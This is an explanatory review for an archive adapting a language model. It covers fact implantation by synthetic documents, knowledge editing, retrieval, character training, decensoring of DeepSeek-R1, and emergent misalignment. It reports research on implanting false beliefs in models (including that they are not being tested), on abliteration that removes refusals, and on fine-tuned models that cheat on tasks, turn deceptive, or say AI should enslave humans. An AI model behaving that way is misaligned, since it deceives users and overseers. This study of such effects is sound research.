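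*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes a method for training a model on a small collection of documents. A program lists the people, places and things in the documents, and a language model writes new texts about how they relate to each other. GPT-4 Turbo expanded 1.3 million tokens into 455 million this way. A model trained on these texts and tested without the documents gained 80% as much accuracy as it would have from consulting them during the test. Training on repeated rephrasings of the documents helped much less, and the benefit of each extra batch soon shrank.

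Synthetic document fine-tuning, which Anthropic researchers described in April 2025, trains a model on generated documents written as if a particular claim were true, even when it is false. Safety researchers use it in experiments to give models false beliefs, such as that nobody is testing them.

To teach a model a claim, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. A language model proposes documents that might exist in that world, such as textbook chapters and news reports, then writes and revises them. The researchers train the target model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using next-token prediction and a rank-64 adapter. Writing the documents costs about $80 per claim. Models typically start to act on the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

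Varied training documents help a model use a fact more than they help it repeat the fact. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied without changing their number, answers to direct questions barely changed, but performance on tasks that depended indirectly on the fact improved a lot. Stating the claim clearly and consistently across documents also helped, but citing famous institutions made little difference compared with citing none.

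### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned recent events, some were plausible technical errors, and some contradicted basic science. They compared three methods: putting a persuasive text in the prompt, editing the weights directly, and training on synthetic documents.

One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how widely the model used the claim, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test how firmly the model held to it, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model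 argue against the claim for four turns.

The remaining tests used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The researchers trained it to separate true statements from false ones, then checked how it classified the implanted claim.

The prompted model used the false claims in its work but often gave them up under pressure. Direct editing did badly on almost every test. Training on synthetic documents did well on all three kinds of test, except with the most blatant falsehoods. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the original model gave a claim was a good predictor of whether training would succeed.

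A stricter probe still separated most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. It missed only the most plausible ones, which were all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the model disbelieved the other falsehoods, since the probe may have detected the unusual style of the synthetic documents.

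These results are fairly encouraging for the archive, because its corrections are true and few of them contradict basic facts about the world. But the method can also make a model bring up a topic it was trained on where it isn't relevant. One model, trained on synthetic documents containing a false claim about an ALS drug, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix reduced this effect.

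Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained this way on one claim also became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. To avoid a new training run for each claim, they trained a single 8-billion-parameter model on documents about up to 10,000 claims, always with the claim in the prompt, so that it would treat any claim placed there as its own knowledge. On simple questions about claims it had not trained on, the share of answers that relied on the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. The resulting beliefs were easier to argue the model out of than beliefs from separate training. The method also doesn't suit an archive, because readers benefit when the model cites the catalogue entry an answer came from.

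Even when a model believes a claim, it may not behave as the user hoped. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model trained on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on training tasks as compatible with good behaviour. The model still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to cheat.

### Editing one fact directly

Direct editing calculates a change to the weights without using the training documents. It treats a matrix *W* in a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. When the model reads about a subject, *W* turns a list of numbers *k* into another list that helps produce the answer. The method finds the list *v* that would produce the new answer, then looks for a change Δ such that (*W* + Δ)*k* = *v*. AlphaEdit, the version that Slocum and colleagues tested, also requires Δ to have almost no effect on a sample of inputs for other facts.

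This works for the edited sentence, but most facts also affect the answers to other questions. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing who the musician Prince's sibling is. The model should then name the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the answer to a question about the founder's sibling should change too. The model's answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same.

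RippleEdits is a set of questions that checks such consequences. *SUIT* (2025) reports these scores for three editing methods after 100 separate edits:

| Question after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same fact, with another name for the subject | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Logical consequences, such as who the new sibling's sibling is | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Facts about the new answer, such as the sibling's profession | 26% | 48% | 50% |
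| The same fact, with the subject described instead of named | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The two newer methods handle a change of name perfectly but fail whenever the model has to work out who the subject is. *ChainEdit* (2025) also calls logical consequences the most difficult category. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) groups the questions differently and reports that typical methods updated about 63% of the related facts that should change, but also altered about 65% of those that should have stayed the same. A user who edits a fact this way can't rely on the model to update the related facts that should change or to leave the others alone.

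### Looking facts up

Users can instead leave the weights unchanged and supply the relevant text with each question. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt. To correct a fact, the user edits the record in the collection, and the next answer can use the new version. The user can keep the same collection when switching models, so the facts don't depend on the upstream developer's decisions.

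Retrieval can fail when the model controls whether to search. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) points out that the model may skip the search because it has learned just enough to give a confident wrong answer. The archive can avoid this by running a search for every enquiry. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists problems that are harder to avoid. Software usually splits documents into short passages, which can separate a fact from its context, and the search may miss some of the passages needed to answer a question. The passages it finds must share limited space in the prompt, and the model may misread them.

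Retrieval and training can also work together. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares them on four question sets. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 22.0 without documents, 25.6 with the documents trained into its weights, 28.0 with their text in the prompt, and 30.6 with both. Llama 3.2 1B is a very small model, but Back and colleagues similarly conclude that adapters work best as a complement to retrieval.

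### Which method suits which fact

The archive should have the model look up box contents, depositors and shelf marks instead of training it on them. These facts are numerous, they change, and a nearly right answer is useless. Training would also be expensive. If each of 100,000 catalogue entries needed 2,000 synthetic documents of 500 tokens, the total would be 100 billion tokens, as much as Ai2 used for Olmo 3's midtraining. At $80 per 40,000 documents, writing the documents would cost $400,000. This estimate is probably too high, since one document can cover several entries and new facts don't have to displace old ones. With the 350-fold expansion in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, a catalogue of 5 million tokens would become about 1.75 billion tokens. Even then, the archive would have to train the model again whenever the catalogue changed.

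Corrected attributions are harder, because the model may have learned the old version from the web. Putting the correction in the prompt will often be enough, but the archive should test what happens when a reader insists on the old attribution. If the model returns to it, and the correction affects many answers, training on synthetic documents is worth trying. A good candidate would be a famous chronicle that turned out to be a forgery. The documents should explain the evidence and what follows from it, so that the model stops citing the chronicle in answers about the period. Direct editing is poorly suited to such a case because it is bad at updating what follows from a correction.

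Training is also useful for teaching the model background knowledge that helps it understand an enquiry, such as former place names or which office kept which records. A reader may ask about a village by a name that fell out of use a century ago, and a search will fail if neither the catalogue nor the model connects the two names. Training on varied texts generated from the archive's guides could teach the model these connections, and an occasional mistake in them would do less harm than a mistake in a shelf mark.

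Choosing retrieval also changes how the archive should train its house style. The staff's replies are full of shelf marks the model hasn't learned, so training on them unchanged could teach it to invent shelf marks in the correct format. The archive can put the relevant catalogue entry in the prompt of each training example, so the model learns to copy the shelf mark from it. Some examples should have no matching entry and a reply saying that the staff found nothing, so the model also learns when to reply that it has no answer.

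## Changing character, values and political slant

Retrieval can give the archive's model the right documents about the border war, but the model still writes the answer. It can describe the same event as a liberation or an occupation, and it can mention only one side's dead. To remove the developer's slant, the archive has to change how the model selects facts and words them, which people often call changing its values.

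### Four meanings of "values"

People use "character" to mean at least four things about a model: its tone, the opinions it states when asked, the values or traits it favours when a test makes it choose between them, and how it behaves when a user pushes back or a situation differs from its training. Changing one of these doesn't necessarily change the others.

Fine-tuning can change a model's tone without changing the substance of its answers. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to be caring, sarcastic or poetic, then asked each one where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version mocked the user and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone, but all of them declined to help, as the original model had.

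A model's description of itself is also a poor guide to what it does. Earlier research cited by Maiya and colleagues found that assigning a persona in the prompt changed a model's answers about its own personality much more than it changed the model's behaviour.

A model's stated positions can vary even within one topic. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) describes a test of 31 facts that are politically sensitive in China, some worded neutrally and others provocatively. An 8-billion-weight model strongly favoured the true statement that the government used troops against protesters at Tiananmen Square in 1989. But it favoured a false alternative, by a similar margin, over the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. A user who checked only the first, neutral statement would have concluded that the model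 was accurate on the topic.

### Which stage of training sets them

Downstream users have a lot of control over a model's values if fine-tuning sets them, but little chance of changing them if pretraining does. Two studies from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about which stage sets them.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. They measured each bias by comparing a model's answers. To test for anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number, they asked a model how much it would allocate for some purpose, then asked again after mentioning a figure of 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

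The researchers used two base models, Ai2's OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different sets of instructions. They fine-tuned each base model on each set separately, with three random seeds per combination. A model's biases should resemble those of models trained on the same instructions if they came from the fine-tuning data, or those of models with the same base if they came from pretraining.

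Models with the same base resembled each other more than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data. The silhouette score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. A score of 0.104 still means the groups overlap a lot, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's claim that models "overwhelmingly" keep their pretraining biases. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which could explain some of the difference. However, Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fully fine-tuned.

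One of the biases, belief bias, was only visible after fine-tuning. It is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds plausible. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After their developers' fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. The base model seems to have influenced the direction of the bias, even though testing it before fine-tuning would have shown almost no bias.

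Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied political stances. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion weights, and at regular intervals asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o labelled each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. When the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

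Stances moved early in supervised fine-tuning, and the direction depended on the dataset. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model, the smallest Llama's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. It had reached roughly its final level after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts match the datasets' own leanings, since 72% of the sampled WildChat examples on these topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they can easily change a model's politics without intending to.

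Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training and report that it changed stances very little. They suspected that the data was the reason, because the preferred and rejected answers in popular preference datasets differ mostly in style and length and seldom take opposite positions. To test this, they generated pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. The table shows how much each method changed the share of answers supporting immigration, in percentage points. The last column is for training in which the supporting answer was always preferred. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF.

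| Method | Popular preference data | Pairs with opposite stances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | +11 | 0 |
| DPO | +2 | +53 |
| SimPO | +18 | +15 |

The two columns may not come from the same starting model, but they suggest that opposing pairs made a big difference only with DPO. The KL penalty probably explains why PPO had no effect, since a lower β allowed larger shifts. DPO moved the model only partway toward a preferred stance that the model had rarely taken before. Popular preference data sometimes shifted stances too, as when SimPO raised the supporting share on climate change by 27 points.

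The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bhatia and colleagues tracked how each model changed during post-training, and say they did not test the effect of pretraining. The studies also measured different things. A dataset can directly state an opinion on immigration, but few training examples show how much an irrelevant number should affect a decision. Their results still conflict on how much a new instruction dataset can change a model. Researchers could test this directly by swapping datasets between base models and measuring political stances.

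*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests how pretraining and fine-tuning could both shape a model's values. In this experiment, developers added material expressing chosen values to the pretraining data. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap between the models appeared only after fine-tuning designed to bring out the same values.

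### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, proposes a more general account of how pretraining and post-training fit together. It starts from the observation that predicting text often requires predicting people. In one example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a base model has to represent what David wants. In this account, pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

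This account predicts that training the Assistant to give an answer will make it more like the sort of person who would give that answer. Suppose the archive trained its model to say that it knows nothing about the border war, just to keep the model off the subject. Since that would be false, the training might teach the model to be a character that lies. Training it to say that it can't discuss the war would avoid that risk.

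Marks and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for the account, including how models generalise and how assistants describe themselves. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on text saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The account could also explain why training a model to behave badly in one narrow way sometimes changes its whole character. Assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. For example, when asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's Claude wrote about "our ancestors".

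The third kind comes from the models' internal activations. Before post-training, these already contain a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining, and that adding them to the activations of the fully post-trained model still changes its behaviour. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotions equally well from the activations of base and instruction-tuned models.

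Some evidence also suggests that post-training does more than select a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task Claude tends to prefer and a harmful one, and had the model continue the user's text. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many such tests, the base model gave each result a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected text that the user was supposed to be writing. Other studies have found a small number of internal features that exist only after post-training, many of them related to refusals.

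The evidence may also be biased, because features that carry over from pretraining could be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. The account is hard to disprove because it can explain even mistakes no person would make. When a model says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, for example, Marks and colleagues suggest that it is simulating a person badly. They are unsure whether the Assistant explains all of a model's behaviour. The underlying network might have goals of its own, or it might learn a simple mechanism for switching between personas.

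Training could also select the wrong character. *I'm Bearish on Personas for ASI Safety*, a LessWrong post, warns that rewarding answers that sound virtuous could produce a persona that only signals virtue. The archive has a smaller version of this problem. If it rewards answers that sound balanced, it might get a model that adds "historians disagree" to the same one-sided account.

### Character training by a small team

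AI companies often use character training to shape an assistant's personality and apparent values. Maiya and colleagues published the first open version, which is probably the best evidence that a small team can do this too. They trained 11 personas, from humorous and loving to deliberately harmful, on each of three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

For each persona, the researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following the constitution, and the smaller model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then trained the smaller model, using DPO and a rank-64 adapter, to make the larger model's answers more likely than its own.

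The partly trained model then generated more data about its new character: 10,000 reflections on itself, such as biographies and descriptions of its values, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides. The last step was one pass of supervised fine-tuning on this data.

To avoid relying on what a model says about itself, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without naming its choice. A judge model then inferred which one it had picked. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models came from three different developers, so for this kind of preference, the same fine-tuning largely overrode the differences between them.

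The researchers also tested whether the character was stable. They used eight instructions to tell each model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self, and a classifier tried to identify the persona from the answers. Models that had only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which adds a trait's direction to the model's activations, worked well on two of the models but poorly on Qwen. The trained models kept their personas best on average.

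In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model replied after the user wrote "Tell me more". The classifier's score for recognising the right persona, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the self-generated data, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

These tests mainly measure how the models express themselves. A classifier can recognise sarcasm without measuring the model's values, and telling a model to stop role-playing is a mild form of pressure. GLM 4.5 Air also both supplied the training answers and judged which traits the models chose, which could bias the results. Human raters could check for this. None of the tests measured whether a persona would survive further training on another task.

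The personas also had side effects. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving persona and to 47.9 with one devoted to human flourishing, and both drops are well outside the margin of error. These results are an exception to Maiya and colleagues' conclusion that only the harmful persona notably reduced general ability. An archive that wanted a kinder model would need to check that it hadn't also become less accurate.

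### Removing censorship from DeepSeek-R1

Other users have already tried to fix a problem like the archive's with the border war. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that avoided or distorted subjects the Chinese government censors. A month later, the American search company Perplexity released a modified version called R1 1776.

Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, according to *R1 1776*, a directory entry on There's AI For That. The company then collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages that had triggered censored responses, and trained R1 on new answers with the reasoning written out. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* notes that Perplexity did not disclose where those answers came from. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the new answers had a slant of their own.

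Perplexity claims on the page accompanying the weights that *R1 1776* gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The company tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and judge models to measure how often it evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. It also reports that maths and reasoning scores stayed about the same. These results, which are the company's own, support the claim that R1 1776 answers questions R1 avoided, but a direct answer can still be biased in what it emphasises or leaves out.

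*R1dacted* (2025) used 10,030 prompts that triggered censorship in DeepSeek's R1. The model either refused to answer or gave template-like responses that praised China without accurately answering the question. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, did the same but much less often. R1 and V3 share a pretrained base, so much of R1's censorship probably came from later training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that R1's censorship also passes to smaller models trained on its output, so users can inherit it without downloading R1.

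China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025), published shortly before R1 1776, argues that tests covering only forbidden subjects miss much of how Chinese propaganda works. Officials also tell the media which facts and interpretations to emphasise, and bury unwelcome information under preferred content. The researchers found signs of these tactics even in smaller versions of R1 that other people had released as "uncensored". *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes how models that also handle images have shifted from refusing to reframing, which a count of refusals would miss.

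A model can give a biased answer even when it has learned the facts it omits. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a Chinese model generated the claim that the government had always protected Uyghur cultural traditions. The researchers then presented the exchange as a transcript from a censored AI, followed by an analysis for the model to complete. The analysis mentioned reported restrictions on the Uyghur language in schools. Under the persona selection model, the same weights could produce both a persona that defends the government and one that criticizes it.

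*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that refusals and slant can be separate. Ko compared two open models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with versions modified by abliteration, a popular method that finds the direction in a model's activations responsible for refusals and removes it from the weights. The models judged 22 pairs of statements, mostly about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen protests, in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan).

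On a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's), the original Bolt scored 0.58 in traditional characters, 0.57 in English and 0.05 in simplified characters. It rated "Taiwan is part of the PRC" 91% likely to be true in simplified characters and 6% in traditional ones. Abliteration changed its scores by at most 0.06, mostly by making it agree more with both sides.

Ko also examined 740,000 web documents and found that text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters as in traditional ones. Pretraining text is therefore a plausible cause of the difference, though this finding doesn't prove it. NVIDIA is an American company, so a model can apparently have this slant without a Chinese developer putting it there.

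Abliteration only removes something from a model, whereas Perplexity trained R1 on new answers, which could also have changed its framing. The evidence shows that users can remove refusals without necessarily removing the slant, but not how much of R1's slant remains in R1 1776.

### The archive's account of the war

The archive can list some of the slant it wants to remove, such as the model's names for the war and the disputed towns and its claim about who attacked first, but not omissions nobody has noticed. The archive should therefore measure how the model describes the war before training it on corrections.

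The archive could follow Ko in pairing every statement that favours one country with one that favours the other, so that a model that agrees more often doesn't appear to have changed sides. It should test the model in the national language, in English and in the language of the developer's country, since the answers may differ. To find omissions, staff could list the facts that a fair account of each event should include and check how many the model mentions unprompted.

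People should score the answers by reading them rather than by counting words. In Ko's study, keyword scoring penalised the models closest to Taipei's position, mostly because they mentioned Beijing's claim in order to attribute or deny it. An archive that penalised every use of the foreign government's name for the war would also wrongly penalise an answer that explained where the name came from.

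Supervised fine-tuning is a reasonable first step because it changed models' stances quickly in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues. The training examples should include summaries, translations, biographies and picture captions as well as direct questions about the war. If the archive then uses DPO, the two answers in each pair should have the same length and tone but give different accounts of the war. Otherwise the model may learn only which style the staff prefer.

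The archive can't list every part of the slant, so it could also train general habits, with statements such as "When sources disagree, I say whose account I am giving". If the persona selection model is right, such habits would carry over to new subjects. Maiya and colleagues showed that a similar method changes a model's manner across many prompts, but they didn't test how it describes history.

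The archive can test this itself by leaving some subjects out of the training, such as refugees, the peace treaty and the lives of individual officers. If the answers on those subjects improve about as much as the rest, the change is probably general. If they don't, the archive has corrected only the items on its list. It should repeat these tests after every later round of training.

The planned training on digitised newspapers needs particular care because papers printed during the war probably favoured the archive's own country and may have passed through its censors. Training on them could replace the foreign government's slant with a domestic one, which the staff might find harder to notice.

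## Unintended effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects that the training data never mention, as well as on those they cover. Training on wartime newspapers would change the model's account of the war, but it could also change the model's answers on unrelated subjects. A user who knows every example in a dataset may therefore still be unable to predict all of its effects on the model.

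Unintended effects are a problem of precision. Suppose an archive trains its model to end every reply with a shelf mark. Counting the shelf marks in replies to new enquiries measures reach. To measure precision, the archive has to give the old and new versions of the model hundreds of other prompts, such as medical questions and requests for translations, and compare the answers. Any difference other than the shelf mark is a side effect, whether or not it does harm.

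Side effects are likely because a model doesn't have separate weights for each subject. The internal features that help it write a formal reply about a legal deed also help it write about medicine, so training that strengthens a feature in one setting tends to strengthen it in others. The score on the intended task doesn't show these side effects. In *Training Prompt Matters* (2026), researchers reworded the training prompts for Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B without changing their meaning. The wording barely affected performance on the tasks in the training data, but it greatly affected how much the models forgot and how well they handled new tasks.

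### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example of a side effect. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. Some recommended violence or crime, and others claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They first reported it in February 2025 and published further experiments in *Nature* in January 2026.

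Their main test used eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These are all older models now, but the rate rose with ability, which gives no reason to think newer models are immune. Because the researchers selected the questions, the rates don't show how often an ordinary user would get a misaligned answer.

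Control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code didn't have the same effect, so the cause wasn't programming data in general. Another control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned either. Since the answers were the same, the flawed code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply. Giving someone flawed code suggests malice unless they asked for it, as the teacher did. This explanation fits the persona selection model.

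In the same study, models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't show the broad misalignment seen in the models trained on insecure code. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests, so a user who tested only refusals could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The format of a question also affects how often fine-tuned models give misaligned answers. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models on number sequences written by another model that had been instructed to be evil, and left those instructions out of the training data. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts. Asking for answers in a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected when asked plain questions.

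The effect can occur without a developer's post-training. A Qwen base model trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers, and did so more often than its post-trained version. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers had to place each question inside a programming task to get usable answers from the base model, which made it hard to separate misalignment from ordinary insecure code.

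Other kinds of bad data have similar effects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every dataset caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Because a reward carries little information, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

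Most of this evidence comes from datasets that researchers deliberately filled with bad answers, usually written by a model. Ordinary data has had milder effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, it became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 training steps. In another experiment, models that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% for misalignment on the main test but became more deceptive. Betley and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

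### Old bird names

The side effects of narrow fine-tuning don't have to be malicious. In a 2025 follow-up, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues summarise the result in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, writing that the model can adopt a broader 19th-century persona and change its answers to questions unrelated to birds. Betley and his co-authors call this "weird generalization".

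A likely reason is that archaic bird names mostly appear in old books. A model can fit the training examples by learning the names alone, or by writing more like an old book in general. The examples don't distinguish between these solutions, because both produce the right names.

The archive's plan to train on digitised newspapers carries a similar risk. Training on text from a century ago could lead the model to express the attitudes of that time, even in answers about modern subjects. Adding recent text would help, and so might labelling each article with its date, so that the model learns to limit the old style to old articles.

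### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through features that represent kinds of character. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked 1,000 that became more active after training on bad answers, then found the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them less misaligned.

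On this account, a bad character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss but also makes its other habits more common. The account's distinctive prediction is that side effects should form a recognisable character, and that suppressing a few features should reduce many side effects at once. However, different datasets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour. Obviously wrong advice, for instance, activated features for sarcasm and led to more absurd answers.

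Another explanation involves superposition, the idea that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for unrelated concepts overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, moving the activations 10 units along one also moves them 2 units along the other. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minegishi and colleagues that applies this idea to emergent misalignment. If overlap is the cause, side effects could link concepts that are unrelated in meaning, and the links could differ between models. An explanation based on character gives no reason to expect either effect.

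Shared context could also spread a new behaviour to other subjects. Training examples often share a system prompt or formatting markers that also appear in later conversations. If training ties the behaviour to this shared text, removing the text should remove the side effect, even with the same weights and question. The results with Python templates partly support this, because a familiar format raised the rate of misaligned answers. But shared context explains only where a side effect appears, not why training on flawed code leads to malicious answers in particular.

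Awasthi and colleagues give a mathematical account of spillover that applies to neural networks in general. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on inputs the user didn't mean to affect. For example, suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, its output on the training prompt is *a* + *b*, and the user wants to raise that output by 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, raises each weight by 0.5. The output on an unrelated prompt also rises by 0.5 if it equals *a*, but doesn't change if it equals *a* − *b*.

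Making the weights move less doesn't necessarily help. If the two outputs are 10*a* + 10*b* and 10*a*, each weight has to rise by only 0.05, but the unrelated output still rises by 0.5. For larger models, Awasthi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

spillover ≥ *c* · (γ*R*/σ)²

Here *c* is a constant, and *R* is the size of the change training must make on its own examples. σ is an upper bound on how sensitive the outputs on those examples are to a change in the weights. The overlap γ is the smallest average response of the other outputs to any weight change the examples can produce. In the first two-weight example, *R* is 1, γ is about 0.71 and σ is about 1.41, so γ*R*/σ is 0.5, the same as the unwanted change. In the second, γ and σ are both ten times larger and the ratio stays the same.

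This account predicts that spillover depends on the overlap, not on how similar two prompts look or how far the weights move. Experiments on linear and simple non-linear models supported the prediction. However, the theorem assumes a squared-error loss and few training examples, and its guarantee weakens as the dataset grows, so it may not apply well to a dataset of 6,000 coding requests. The formula also predicts only the amount of change, not whether the new answers will be malicious or resemble 19th-century ones.

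The explanations can all be partly right, because they describe the same change at different levels. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for the geometric explanations in Qwen models. Activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning explained 22% to 52% of the variation in how harmless each answer was afterwards. When the activations for training and test prompts overlapped more, fine-tuning shifted them in more similar directions. The study looked at one layer at a time and used LoRA as its only fine-tuning method.

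The outcome also depends on when pretraining stopped. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned intermediate versions of Olmo 3 on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. Results varied similarly in a test where the prompt contained about 100 facts about a historical figure, none of which identified the person on its own. From 2 trillion tokens of pretraining onwards, the 32-billion-weight model could name Adolf Hitler from such facts about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on further questions about him, such as who his doctor was, ranged from 20% to 95% between neighbouring versions. Ordinary test scores stayed stable throughout, so a user choosing a base model by its scores would not see this variation.

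### Subliminal learning

The evidence so far involves training data with at least a loose visible connection to the side effect. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a trait can also pass between models through data with no apparent connection to it, which they call subliminal learning.

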